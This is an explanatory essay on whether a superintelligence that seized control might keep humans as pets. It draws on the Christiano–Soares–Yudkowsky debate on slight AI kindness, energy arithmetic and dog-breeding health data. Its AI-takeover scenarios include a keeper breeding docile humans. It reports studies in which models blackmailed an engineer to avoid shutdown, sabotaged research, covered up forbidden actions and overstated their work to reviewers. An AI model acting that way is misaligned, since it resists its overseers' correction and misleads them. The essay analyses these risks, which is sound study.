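If people love dogs for their work, as Chira's finding suggests, a society that stopped herding could lose its custom of treating dogs well over generations. But an individual attachment doesn't usually depend on its original cause. Shepherds can keep an old dog that hasn't moved a sheep in years, and city families now love breeds that their great-grandparents valued for killing rats.

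Someone might also protect an animal without feeling warmly towards it, out of religious duty or a belief that every species ought to continue. Like someone who loves the animal, they value it for itself, or at least for a reason that remains when it stops being useful. So to keep people well, a superintelligence would need some terminal value that human well-being satisfied, but it wouldn't need to feel affection for them.

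Still, affection doesn't reliably protect animals. People tend to feel it for particular animals, and many who adore their dog eat pigs without much thought. If Herzog is right, affection also follows fashion, so a breed can become less popular without having changed.

### Could humans do what dogs did?

The economist Tyler Cowen interprets the same history more cheerfully in *The canine model of AGI*, a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He says babies and dogs already manipulate humans with superintelligent skill. Dogs "induced humans to be fond of them", and people now buy them toys and advanced surgery. Humans have also helped friendly dogs to breed and often put down nasty ones. Dogs didn't have to plan any of this, because going along with humans led to more puppies than biting them would have.

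Cowen then extends the comparison with dogs to chatbots. He argues that the bots that please users will spread, because users will recommend them and companies will market them. He expects people to grow fond of these bots and spend rather too much money on them, and he thinks really smart bots will learn from dogs how to be loved. He calls this a "Darwinian/Coasean equilibrium". "Coasean" refers to the economist Ronald Coase, known for the idea that parties who can bargain easily tend to find an arrangement that suits them both. Cowen asks why people who worry about AI assume there would be no such gains from trade.

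Cowen's model depends on humans still being the keepers. Friendly dogs did well because people controlled which dogs lived and bred, and no dog could do better by getting rid of people. A chatbot is in the same position as long as people can switch it off and choose another. An AI that could secure its own hardware and electricity would no longer need to please anyone. The model may therefore describe the next few years quite well but apply very little to a superintelligence that has taken over.

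The hopeful argument about pets requires reversing the model, so that humans make a superintelligence fond of them. People would have some advantages over dogs. They could study what the AI responded to and change their behavior without waiting for evolution. They could also talk to it, an ability dogs have done remarkably well without.

But Archer's beetle can live off ants only because ants already feed and tend one another in response to certain signals, which the beetle copies. The same signals would not stop a spider from eating it. Dogs likewise encountered a species that already spent years raising helpless young and was easily moved by big eyes. Charm would help humans only if the superintelligence already had some tendency to look after things, and humans could find that tendency and a way to trigger it.

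A superintelligence might also be harder to exploit than people are. People who read Lorenz's explanation of why kittens seem adorable still find them adorable, because humans can't rewrite their own responses. An AI that noticed it was spending resources on humans because of a quirk might be able to remove the quirk, though it might not want to. Most parents who learn why they love their children don't want to stop loving them, and an AI that really valued people might likewise choose to go on valuing them.

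Unlike dogs, which had to rely on humans as they found them, people are building the AI systems they may one day depend on. They therefore have a chance to make those systems respond to humans with care before anyone has to rely on it.

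## Whether an AI would care about humans even slightly

Keeping a dog takes a noticeable share of a person's money and time. A superintelligence could keep every living human with a far smaller share of its resources, so humans might survive even if it cared about them much less than people care about their dogs. Researchers who think an AI takeover would be a disaster still disagree about whether to expect even that much care.

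### What sparing Earth would cost

The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity uses about 1.8 × 10¹³, according to *Welfare Biology and AI*. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might build a Dyson sphere, which surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a gap to let some sunlight through.

The gap would be tiny, because Earth catches only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc with an area of πR², where R is Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres). At Earth's distance from the Sun, d (149.6 million kilometres), sunlight has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's share is the ratio of these areas, R²/4d².

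In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues against people who conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because it would hardly notice the loss. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is about $77. Arnault can afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

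Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system gives an AI no motive to spare anyone. He adds that if its builders could make it care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people would need about 800 billion watts.

It still matters that keeping people alive would take few resources, because even a weak motive could then be enough to save them. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would use to give existing weaker agents what they want. The table applies three such shares to the Sun's total energy output.

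| Amount of energy | Trillions of watts | Compared with the sunlight Earth receives |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth of the Sun's output | 385,000,000 | 2,200 times as much |
| A billionth of the Sun's output | 385,000 | 2.2 times as much |
| Sunlight that Earth receives | 175,000 | |
| A trillionth of the Sun's output | 385 | 0.2% |
| Humanity's present energy use | 18 | 0.01% |
| Eight billion human bodies | 0.8 | 0.0005% |

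An AI that set aside a millionth or a billionth of its energy for people could leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. A trillionth would be too little for that, but it would still give people 21 times as much energy as they use now, or 48 kilowatts each. They would have to grow food under lamps. If crops turned 1% of the light into food, feeding everyone would take 80 trillion watts, about a fifth of their supply.

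These figures assume the AI already has all of the Sun's energy. Just after a takeover, it might have only the energy humanity uses now, and a trillionth of that is 18 watts, too little to keep one person alive. A millionth would be 18 megawatts, enough to power the bodies of 180,000 people. The AI would presumably build its first factories on Earth, so working around billions of people could delay everything it did afterwards. It might also treat them as a threat, since they could fight back or build a rival AI.

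Later, the share of the AI's resources needed to keep humans alive would fall again. If the AI came to control 100 billion stars, a trillionth of their output would be 220 million times the sunlight that Earth receives. A slightly kind AI would therefore have the most reason to get rid of people at the start, unless it was willing to wait until keeping them took only a tiny share of its resources.

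### Christiano's argument from human kindness

In a 2023 comment on an essay by Nate Soares, Christiano argued that Soares and Yudkowsky were too sure an AI would care nothing for people. He took them to believe there was a 90% chance its kindness would be below a trillionth, and perhaps exactly zero. He was arguing only for a tiny amount of kindness, enough for an AI to make a trivial effort for a weaker species but no large sacrifice.

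His main evidence is that humans, he thinks, collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. A millionth of American output in 2005 was about $13 million, and the government spent more than that just on keeping wild horses in holding facilities. But the horses would presumably have preferred to keep roaming, so it is less clear that the money bought them what they wanted.

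If humans are above a millionth, then expecting an AI to be below a trillionth means expecting it to be at least a million times less kind than the only comparable minds we have seen. Christiano accepts that a single example is limited evidence, but he thinks it is better than guessing from first principles which kinds of mind are common. A tiny amount of kindness is so small a disadvantage that neither evolution nor training would do much to remove it. A mind with many messy preferences is also more likely to have at least one that is kind.

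Any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, even if the species itself was not. So humans aren't asking the question just because they happen to be kind. Expecting AIs to like art because humans do, by contrast, would be generalising from a human quirk, and Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake.

Christiano gives a similar answer to the suggestion that kindness is a side effect of caring for babies or relatives, as Archer thinks love of pets is. He replies that training could have side effects of its own. Developers train AIs to imitate human writing and reward them for doing what people like and for seeming kind. Evolution produced kind humans without any such deliberate effort.

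A common objection is that people spend far more on eating animals than on helping them, and that an AI could likewise care slightly about humans but kill everybody in pursuit of something it wanted much more. Christiano partly accepts this. He says people kill cows because it meaningfully helps them get something else they want, and that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Slight kindness would then protect humans only when the AI had little to gain from killing them.

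### Was human kindness an accident?

Yudkowsky thinks humans became kind by a route that AIs won't follow. He and Soares explain why in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website of their 2025 book. They guess that early humans needed to predict what others in their group would do, and found it easiest to use their own brains as a model. To work out what somebody else felt, they partly felt it themselves. That may be why people wince when they see a rock land on someone's toe. An AI doesn't have a human body or start with anything like a human brain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

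On this account, early humans also needed allies and couldn't work out exactly how closely they were related to everyone, so their feelings for family and friends blurred into general goodwill. A species better at mathematics might have developed precise instincts about siblings and cousins and felt nothing for strangers.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give culture a role. They think the Christian belief in equality before God helped end slavery, and they aren't sure people would have reached the same moral view without it. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. They think kindness is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI.

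In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, they also argue that an AI could do without kindness, just as a submarine moves through water without swimming. Soares made the same case earlier in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He supposes that kindness helped our ancestors mainly by making it easier to form alliances. An AI could instead win trust through a record of honesty, or by letting its partners see how it thinks.

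Christiano counted about ten such accidents in Yudkowsky's account and drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if ten different things each made humans a bit kinder, kindness can't be all that strange, and other minds would probably have their own causes of kindness.

Whether this works depends on how the causes combine. Suppose each of ten causes has an even chance of being present in a new kind of mind. If any one of them is enough to produce a little kindness, all but one in 1,024 such minds will have some, whereas if all ten are needed, only one in 1,024 will. Christiano thinks the causes add up, which is closer to the first case and seems plausible for very small amounts of kindness. But the calculation assumes the causes are independent, and an AI might lack nearly all of Yudkowsky's causes at once because it isn't a social animal. Its kindness would then have to come from the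 way people trained it.

Yudkowsky expects that training an AI to be kind would produce something other than kindness. Evolution gave humans desires that once led them to nourishing food and to children, but the same desires now lead them to eat ice cream and have sex with condoms. An AI rewarded for kindness might similarly end up wanting something that merely accompanied kindness during training. Christiano finds this argument inconsistent, because Yudkowsky also accepts that humans stayed kind after leaving the conditions that made them kind.

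Christiano does think one difference between evolution and training matters. Evolution shaped human feelings before humans were very clever, while developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. He agrees that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training it on cases where kindness was a serious handicap.

### What would count as caring?

Soares replied mainly by questioning what Christiano meant by kindness. He granted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he didn't expect an AI to satisfy them that way. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, for example, and only the most careful people might manage to wish for things that left them alive and well. It is also hard to say what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve,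 or whether the AI should let the baby grow up.

He doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they wanted, but he would rather spend it on helping them develop until they understood friendship. He thought that humans who met a young alien civilisation would do much the same, instead of simply granting its wishes. A powerful agent might therefore do nothing to give weaker creatures what they want, even if that took very few resources, because it could use the same resources for something it liked better.

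Christiano answered that most people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. He conceded that some utilitarians might "help" humans in ways most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this unusual. To avoid killing humans, an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. It could ask them what they wanted and respect their autonomy.

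Soares worried that creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the beginning. He gave the example of teenagers, many of whom have foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power.

The exchange shifted Soares's view slightly. He wrote that he was moving towards the idea that a random unfriendly AI would warp existing humans in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported this to a threshold of at least 1 in 1,000, but didn't know what he would eventually conclude. He also acknowledged that saying everyone would die could mislead people if it left out that an AI might store their brain states and run them later. He wasn't sure he was more than 90% confident in his own argument that most kinds of caring would leave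 people dead.

### A narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on their book's website. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from everything it read about, but suppose for the sake of argument that one did. It would have millions or billions of preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and would spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on that one.

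They describe several ways that this could go badly:

- The AI grants any wish within a fixed energy budget, and humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction.
- It satisfies people's cruel and vengeful preferences along with their loving ones.
- It governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.
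- It moves everyone into a computer simulation, where the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. It might alter people to suit itself, or, as Oliver Habryka suggested in the discussion with Christiano, care about an idealised human instead of existing humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares call these outcomes examples, not predictions. A list of bad outcomes doesn't show how likely any of them is, and their argument is more convincing as a reason to doubt that humans would live well than as a reason to doubt that they would survive. In some of their examples, humans survive for a very long time. Dog owners often misjudge what their dogs want, overfeeding them or leaving them alone all day, but the dogs stay alive because their owners want living dogs. An AI with a crude idea of human welfare might keep people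 alive in the same way, as long as that idea required living people.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think this is unlikely. They regard even a small terrarium of happy humans as a narrow target, and in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they argue that an AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. They think that people with enough understanding might one day hit the target by building an AI motivated to do what humans mean, without having to list every human value correctly. But they don't believe current training methods are precise enough.

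### Would a little kindness last?

An AI that started out slightly kind might not stay that way. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares imagines an AI that is nice only when it sees a smiling human through its camera. If it noticed the inconsistency, it could extend its niceness to people it couldn't see, or decide that the niceness was a mistake and remove it. He compares this with a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but feels a slight doubt about it. On reflection, the person may side with the doubt, even though the enjoyment is much stronger.

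Habryka compared kindness to the old concern for gods and for spirits that make plants grow. People who stopped believing in spirits lost that concern because they came to think there was nothing there to care about, not because they became harsher. An AI with much better concepts might come to see "what existing humans want" in the same way. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that most humans would, on reflection, still want to preserve existing people who wanted to live. If so, reflection doesn't always destroy this kind of concern, though an AI might reflect differently.

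Competition among AIs could also eliminate any slight concern for humans. Eli Tyre, who also writes about AI risk, expects many AIs to build successors and compete for resources, with some caring about humans a little more than others. The AIs best at seizing resources would spread, and tiny amounts of caring would be especially likely to disappear. On his view, slight kindness could save humans only if some early AIs had it and the AIs learned to cooperate before many generations passed. A single AI that pulled far ahead of the rest could avoid this competition.

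If being kind sets an AI back only by the energy it gives away, the competitive pressure against kindness is extremely weak. Growing from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings. If two AIs put everything into growth, but one gave up a millionth of its energy at each doubling, it would end up only about 0.004% smaller than its rival. But if sparing Earth delayed it by one doubling, it would be half its rival's size. Competition could also greatly increase the resources needed to protect people. If rival AIs generated enough waste heat to boil the oceans, for example, keeping humans alive would require huge shelters.

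Others in the discussion pointed out that an AI could put its concern for humans aside and compete as hard as any rival, then act on that concern once it was secure. Selection wouldn't remove such an AI. Tyre answers that the earliest AIs may be too short-sighted to plan like this. Even a patient AI would have to keep some humans alive, or at least preserve the means to bring them back, until it was secure.

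### What today's AIs show

Existing AI systems give some evidence about whether training can produce anything like kindness. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned to him. He said that if he had to choose between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he would probably choose Claude. He was still very worried about future systems.

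Earlier tests had shown that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was going to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. In their tests, the model resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in 22% of cases on average.

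Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also gave admirable reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples it fell to about 1%.

They then tried examples in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice. The AI has nothing to gain and takes no action itself. These examples worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also behaved better in a broader set of tests. Separately, the team trained models on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents and stories lasted through later training.

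The advice experiment somewhat supports Christiano's view, because the model applied what it had learned in a very different situation. But a model can decline to blackmail someone without caring about them, and these were still tests that people had designed.

Other results are less encouraging. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the final stages of its training. The effects tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests.

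In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their motives harder to check.

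According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AIs sometimes convince reviewers that they have accomplished something when they haven't, and they seem to downplay problems in general. People do this too, and many of them are kind to animals, so this doesn't show that the AIs lack all concern for people. But developers who rewarded good work got some systems that only appear to do it, and rewarding kindness could likewise produce systems that only appear kind.

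None of these systems has ever had the power to do whatever it liked with humanity. Yudkowsky argues that a person who shows no interest in ruling the world may never have had the chance. Similarly, an AI's good behaviour while people can still retrain it is limited evidence of how it would behave when they no longer could.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks developers should try to make AI care about people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He didn't expect people to be able to keep a much more intelligent machine submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts technically.

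Hinton also addressed the worry that an AI would remove its own kindness. He expected most AIs with maternal instincts to keep them, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is less reassuring if training has given the AI only a habit of acting caringly, which it might not want to keep.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, favored building cooperative relationships between humans and AIs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic to Hinton. He wanted engineers to build AI that could pursue only the goals people gave it, within fixed limits that included empathy and submission to humans.

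Hinton's proposal fits what is known about pets better than most hopes about AI do, because it would give an AI the kind of parental response that humans have to dogs. A good mother also wants her child to grow up and make its own decisions, which few people want for a dog. But a mother's instinct is usually directed at her own children, so developers would have to make an AI extend it to all of humanity, without the biology that produces it in mammals. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the similar idea of raising an AI like a child, because the effects of upbringing depend on the particular way human brains work.

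### Takeover and survival are separate questions

Christiano defends the idea that AIs might be slightly kind to humans, but he still considers AI dangerous. In November 2026, Forbes Australia quoted him as telling an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The quoted remark doesn't cover what would happen to people afterwards. In the exchange with Soares, he put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and said that people should strongly avoid one even if it wouldn't kill billions.

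Greenblatt roughly estimated that if a misaligned AI took over, there would be perhaps a 40% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity and perhaps a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%. He based these estimates partly on the possibility that AIs would be slightly kind and partly on reasons they might have to trade or cooperate. His figures don't count people as killed if the AI let them live out a normal lifespan and then allowed human civilisation to end.

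## What breeding did to animals, and whether kept humans would still be human

An AI that cared enough about humans to keep them alive might still change them. People have been changing dogs for thousands of years, most drastically in the past two hundred, when breeders created most modern breeds. Those breeders were presumably fond of dogs, so their record is good evidence of what can happen to a species when its keepers like it and control its breeding.

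### Flat faces

Bulldogs, French bulldogs and pugs have such short muzzles that many can't breathe properly. Their nostrils are often too narrow, and a large, thick soft palate can narrow the airway further back. Vets call this brachycephalic (short-skulled) obstructive airway syndrome. Affected dogs breathe noisily and may struggle to exercise, sleep or cope with heat. In severe cases they can collapse or die.

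Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, tested 898 dogs from 14 short-skulled breeds in Britain. They listened to each dog's throat with a stethoscope before and after a three-minute run. Only 10.9% of the Pekingese and 17.4% of the Japanese Chins showed no sign of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS). An earlier study had found similar figures for pugs (7%), French bulldogs (10%) and bulldogs (10.9%). But none of the Maltese or Pomeranians had a clinically significant case. Dogs were at greater risk if they were overweight or had flatter faces or narrower nostrils, but these factors together accounted for only 20% of the variation. King Charles spaniels, which have extremely flat faces, had less of the disease than their shape would predict.

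The test is strict, because even a faint noise through the stethoscope rules out a clean result. Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026), in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits*, counted only dogs with breathing noise that a vet could hear without a stethoscope, or with worse symptoms. In a Royal Kennel Club testing scheme, 15.6% of French bulldogs, 18.9% of bulldogs and 19.8% of pugs met this threshold. Breeders choose which dogs to bring to the scheme, so the true rates could be higher. Published estimates for these breeds range from 3.5% to over 60%.

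Ilska and colleagues also estimated the heritability of a dog's breathing grade at between 0.21 and 0.49. Breeders could therefore make these dogs healthier by breeding from the ones that breathe best, without giving up the flat face. Few have tried, and the scheme had tested only about 0.5% of the French bulldogs on the club's British register that were born in the same period. People want these dogs mainly for their looks, and owners often think the noisy breathing is normal for the breed.

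The problem isn't new. *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026) quotes Darwin, who in 1868 listed the heads of bulldogs and pugs among the features of dogs that one might call "monstrosities". It also quotes breeders of the early 1900s who warned that the bulldog's shape was making it ill and shortening its life. In 2019, 17.6% of dogs in British veterinary records still belonged to short-skulled breeds. Vets diagnose 24% more disorders a year in these dogs than in crossbreds. However, short-skulled dogs were more prone than other dogs to only eight of the 30 most common disorders, and less prone to two.

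### Inbreeding and length of life

Dogs of the same breed look alike partly because they are closely related. A puppy usually counts as a member of a breed only if both its parents are registered members, so every dog in the breed descends from a small group of founders. Geneticists measure inbreeding with the inbreeding coefficient, the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. The coefficient is 0.0625 for the offspring of first cousins and 0.25 for the offspring of a brother and sister. Inbreeding is risky because many faulty genes cause disease only in an animal that has two copies.

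In *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health* (2021), Bannasch, Famula and colleagues used DNA from 49,378 dogs to estimate the inbreeding coefficient for 227 breeds. The average was 0.249, so a typical pedigree dog is about as inbred as the offspring of two siblings whose own parents were unrelated. Only 12 breeds were below 0.10.

They then compared 162 of these breeds using records from Agria, a pet insurer that operates mostly in Sweden. Breeds with an inbreeding coefficient above 0.25 needed veterinary care 29% more often than mixed-breed dogs. Breeds between 0.125 and 0.25 needed it 22% more often, and the least inbred breeds 1% more often. Body size seemed to matter more. In their model, a 60-kilogram dog needs 37% more care than an equally inbred 5-kilogram dog, while raising a 30-kilogram dog's inbreeding coefficient from zero to 0.40 adds only 10%.

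Some breeds don't fit the pattern. Border terriers, basenjis and collies are very inbred but fairly healthy, perhaps because earlier dogs with the worst genes left no descendants. Bannasch and colleagues also had only breed averages, so they couldn't check whether the more inbred dogs within a breed got ill more often.

*Longevity of companion dog breeds* (McMillan, Bielby and colleagues, 2024) estimated lifespans from the records of 584,734 British dogs, nearly half of which had died.

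| Dogs | Median lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| All crossbreds | 12.0 |
| All purebreds | 12.7 |
| Purebreds with medium-length skulls | 12.8 |
| Purebreds with long skulls | 12.1 |
| Purebreds with short skulls | 11.2 |
| Lancashire heeler | 15.4 |
| Border terrier | 14.2 |
| Bulldog | 9.8 |
| French bulldog | 9.8 |
| Caucasian shepherd dog | 5.4 |

Short-skulled dogs lived over a year and a half less than dogs with medium-length skulls. But purebreds as a whole outlived crossbreds, which contradicts most earlier research. McMillan and colleagues suggest caution because owners of purebreds tend to spend more on vets, and because the crossbred group combined first-generation Labradoodles with dogs of unknown ancestry. The data also didn't include causes of death, so some dogs may have died in accidents or been put down for being dangerous.

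Life expectancy estimates for a single breed can differ widely. *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs* gives French bulldogs a life expectancy at birth of 4.5 years, less than half of McMillan's figure. The breed became popular suddenly, so an unusually large share of French bulldogs had been born recently, and any of those that had already died had died young. McMillan and colleagues warn that this can make a fashionable breed's life expectancy look shorter than it is.

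Many pedigree dogs are healthy. In the survey behind *Lifetime prevalence of owner-reported medical conditions*, which covered 27,541 American dogs, owners reported no medical conditions for 22.3% of purebreds and 20.7% of mixed-breed dogs. According to *A new future for dog breeding*, a study of English veterinary records found that purebreds had significantly higher rates of 13 of 84 disorders, with large differences between breeds. Bannasch and colleagues point out that breeds such as the Danish-Swedish farmdog have a consistent look without much inbreeding.

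Breeding by humans doesn't have to ruin an animal. The damage is worst in dogs bred for an extreme shape or size that benefits the owner but harms the dog. A superintelligence that kept humans would presumably know far more about genetics than the Victorians did, so it could avoid harming its humans by accident. But that knowledge would protect them only if it cared more about their health than about the traits it was breeding for. Today's breeders know what flat faces do to dogs, and most still don't use a test that would help.

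### Giving birth

Some animals now need people's help to reproduce. *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* reports that, of 275 female bulldogs, French bulldogs and pugs that had had puppies, 38.9% had needed drugs or surgery to deliver at least one litter, according to their owners. Breeds with less flat faces can also have trouble giving birth. In *Incidence and concomitant factors of cesarean sections in the bitch*, Norwich terriers had caesareans for 51.6% of their litters, compared with 4.8% for Gordon setters. McGreevy and colleagues note that commercial turkeys, bred for enormous breasts, have trouble mating naturally.

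A population like this depends on its keeper in a way that street dogs don't. If people stopped helping them breed, some lines of bulldogs could be at serious risk of dying out within a generation, however many were alive. The same would be true of humans whose keeper had bred or altered them so that they couldn't have children without its machines.

### Smaller brains

Domestic animals often have smaller brains than their wild relatives. The usual explanation is that brains use a lot of energy, and an animal can manage with a smaller one once people feed it and keep predators away. That might seem a bad sign for humans looked after by a superintelligence.

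Dogs' brains are more than 24% smaller than wolves' for their body size, according to Garamszegi and Kolm (2024) in *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, but they doubted that domestication was an exceptionally powerful cause. They collected brain and body sizes for 25 species in the dog family and used the other species to predict how big a dog's brain should be. Because modern breeds vary so much, they made the comparison separately for 11 old breeds. Eight had brains within the expected range, and only the Akita, the Alaskan malamute and the chow chow fell below it. The clearest outlier was the raccoon dog, a wild animal that hibernates.

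Wolves may therefore be an unfair comparison. Researchers have also sometimes compared domestic animals with the wrong wild species. Partly for this reason, *Cranial volume and palate length of cats* (Lesch, Kitchener and colleagues, 2022) repeated some old measurements, and still found that domestic cats had smaller braincases than wildcats. Upbringing doesn't seem to explain the difference, at least in pigs. In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, wild boar raised in captivity had brains about as large as those of free-living boar. Feral pigs in Australia, whose ancestors escaped from farms, still differed from wild boar in brain size by 14%.

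Nobody knows exactly when dogs' brains shrank. In *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established* (2026), Cucchi, Herrel and colleagues measured the skull cavities of 185 modern and 22 prehistoric wolves and dogs. Ice Age animals that some archaeologists call "protodogs" showed no reduction. Dogs from western Europe about 5,000 years ago had brains 46% smaller, roughly the size of a small modern terrier's.

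A smaller brain can also be better at some things. Harvard FAS's *How a little nurture, a little nature shaped your dog’s brain* describes scans which suggest that breeding and training have shaped dogs' brains for communicating with people. Dogs presumably lost some abilities that wolves need and gained others that influence humans. Humans under a superintelligence might change in a similar way. This would probably take thousands of years if the only cause were an easier life, but deliberate breeding is much faster.

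### How fast could a keeper change people?

The formula that applied to the foxes also applies to people. In symbols, this "breeder's equation" is:

R = h²S

R is the change in one generation, h² is the heritability, and S is the gap between the chosen parents' average and their whole generation's.

Suppose a superintelligence wanted docile humans and let only the most docile tenth have children. If docility follows a bell curve, the top tenth are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the overall average. (About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) If the heritability of docility is 0.4, the average would rise by 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.7 standard deviations per generation. After three generations, or about 75 years, it would have risen by 2.1 standard deviations, and the average person would be more docile than 98% of people are today.

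The Russian fox team bred about as strictly as this, and its estimate of heritability was only slightly lower.

With such strict breeding, only a tenth of people would have children, so each couple would need to have twenty to keep the population steady. If each couple had four, today's eight billion people would have 1.6 billion children, 320 million grandchildren and 64 million great-grandchildren. A more patient keeper could let the more docile half breed. Four children per couple would then keep the population steady, and average docility would rise by about 0.32 standard deviations per generation. It would take six or seven generations, or roughly 165 years, to get as far as the stricter keeper would in 75.

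The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The keeper can measure docility accurately and fully controls who has children with whom.
- Fathers and mothers are equally select. If the keeper chose only the fathers, the change would be half as large.
- The heritability stays at 0.4. In practice it tends to fall, because selection uses up the genetic differences it works on.
- People's surroundings stay the same, so that upbringing doesn't push docility up or down.

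The equation therefore predicts change over a few generations better than over twenty. It also covers only the trait the keeper selects for, but other traits can change if the same genes affect them, or if the chosen parents happen to share them.

Inbreeding would be a further problem in a small colony. In the simplest model, with random mating, a population with 20 breeding adults would reach the inbreeding level of the average dog breed in about eleven generations, or less than 300 years. With 1,000 breeding adults, it would take more than 14,000 years. Selecting for docility would speed this up, because the most docile people would often be relatives. A competent keeper could slow inbreeding by choosing couples carefully, as zoos do.

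Gene editing would be faster than any of this. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post about AI breeding humans, also mentions artificial wombs and the possibility of making eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells. With such eggs and sperm, a keeper might run several rounds of embryo selection in a laboratory without waiting for anyone to grow up. Humans don't yet understand most personality traits well enough to edit them reliably, because so many genes each have a tiny effect, but a superintelligence might.

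### A keeper that likes humans for something

A keeper's ability to change humans matters only if the keeper would want to use it. One reason to think it would is that people often breed animals to have more of a trait they like. People who liked friendliness in wolves and their descendants eventually had golden retrievers, and people who liked slightly flat faces eventually had pugs. If a superintelligence enjoyed humans because they were funny, grateful or easy to predict, it could likewise alter them to be more so.

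*Are we the Wolves now?* suggests that an AI might favour obedient people because they would cause less trouble, or small people because they would use fewer resources. The AI might also breed separate groups for separate mental tasks, much as people bred some dogs for sight and others for smell. The post was not well received, and it gives little reason to expect one of these outcomes over another. But the argument requires only that the keeper would prefer humans to be different in some way.

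Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument on the If Anyone Builds It site. They imagine an AI with a drive a bit like conservationism, which preserves humanity but edits it to be "more palatable". They point out that even keen conservationists might edit nature if they had the power, removing the mosquitoes that kill children or the parasites that eat their hosts alive.

That comparison is less alarming than it sounds, since most people would be glad if an AI removed malaria or inherited disease from human life. The main question is whose preferences guide the changes, because an AI that removed only what the people affected wanted gone would be more like a doctor than a dog breeder.

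People can like an animal without wanting to improve it. Those who love wolves generally want them to stay wolves, and zookeepers work to prevent captive tigers from changing. A superintelligence that valued humans as they are could treat them the same way. The breeding of dogs also had causes that might not exist under a single AI. Breeders competed for prizes and customers, which rewarded them for exaggerating whatever traits were in fashion, such as flat faces or long backs. This competition could produce dogs that struggled to breathe even if no breeder wanted that.

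The argument is therefore strongest if the keeper wants to maximize some trait in humans, and weak if it is content with humans as it found them. A keeper's affection doesn't settle which kind it is, since so many pugs are bred precisely because people adore them.

### Something better than a human

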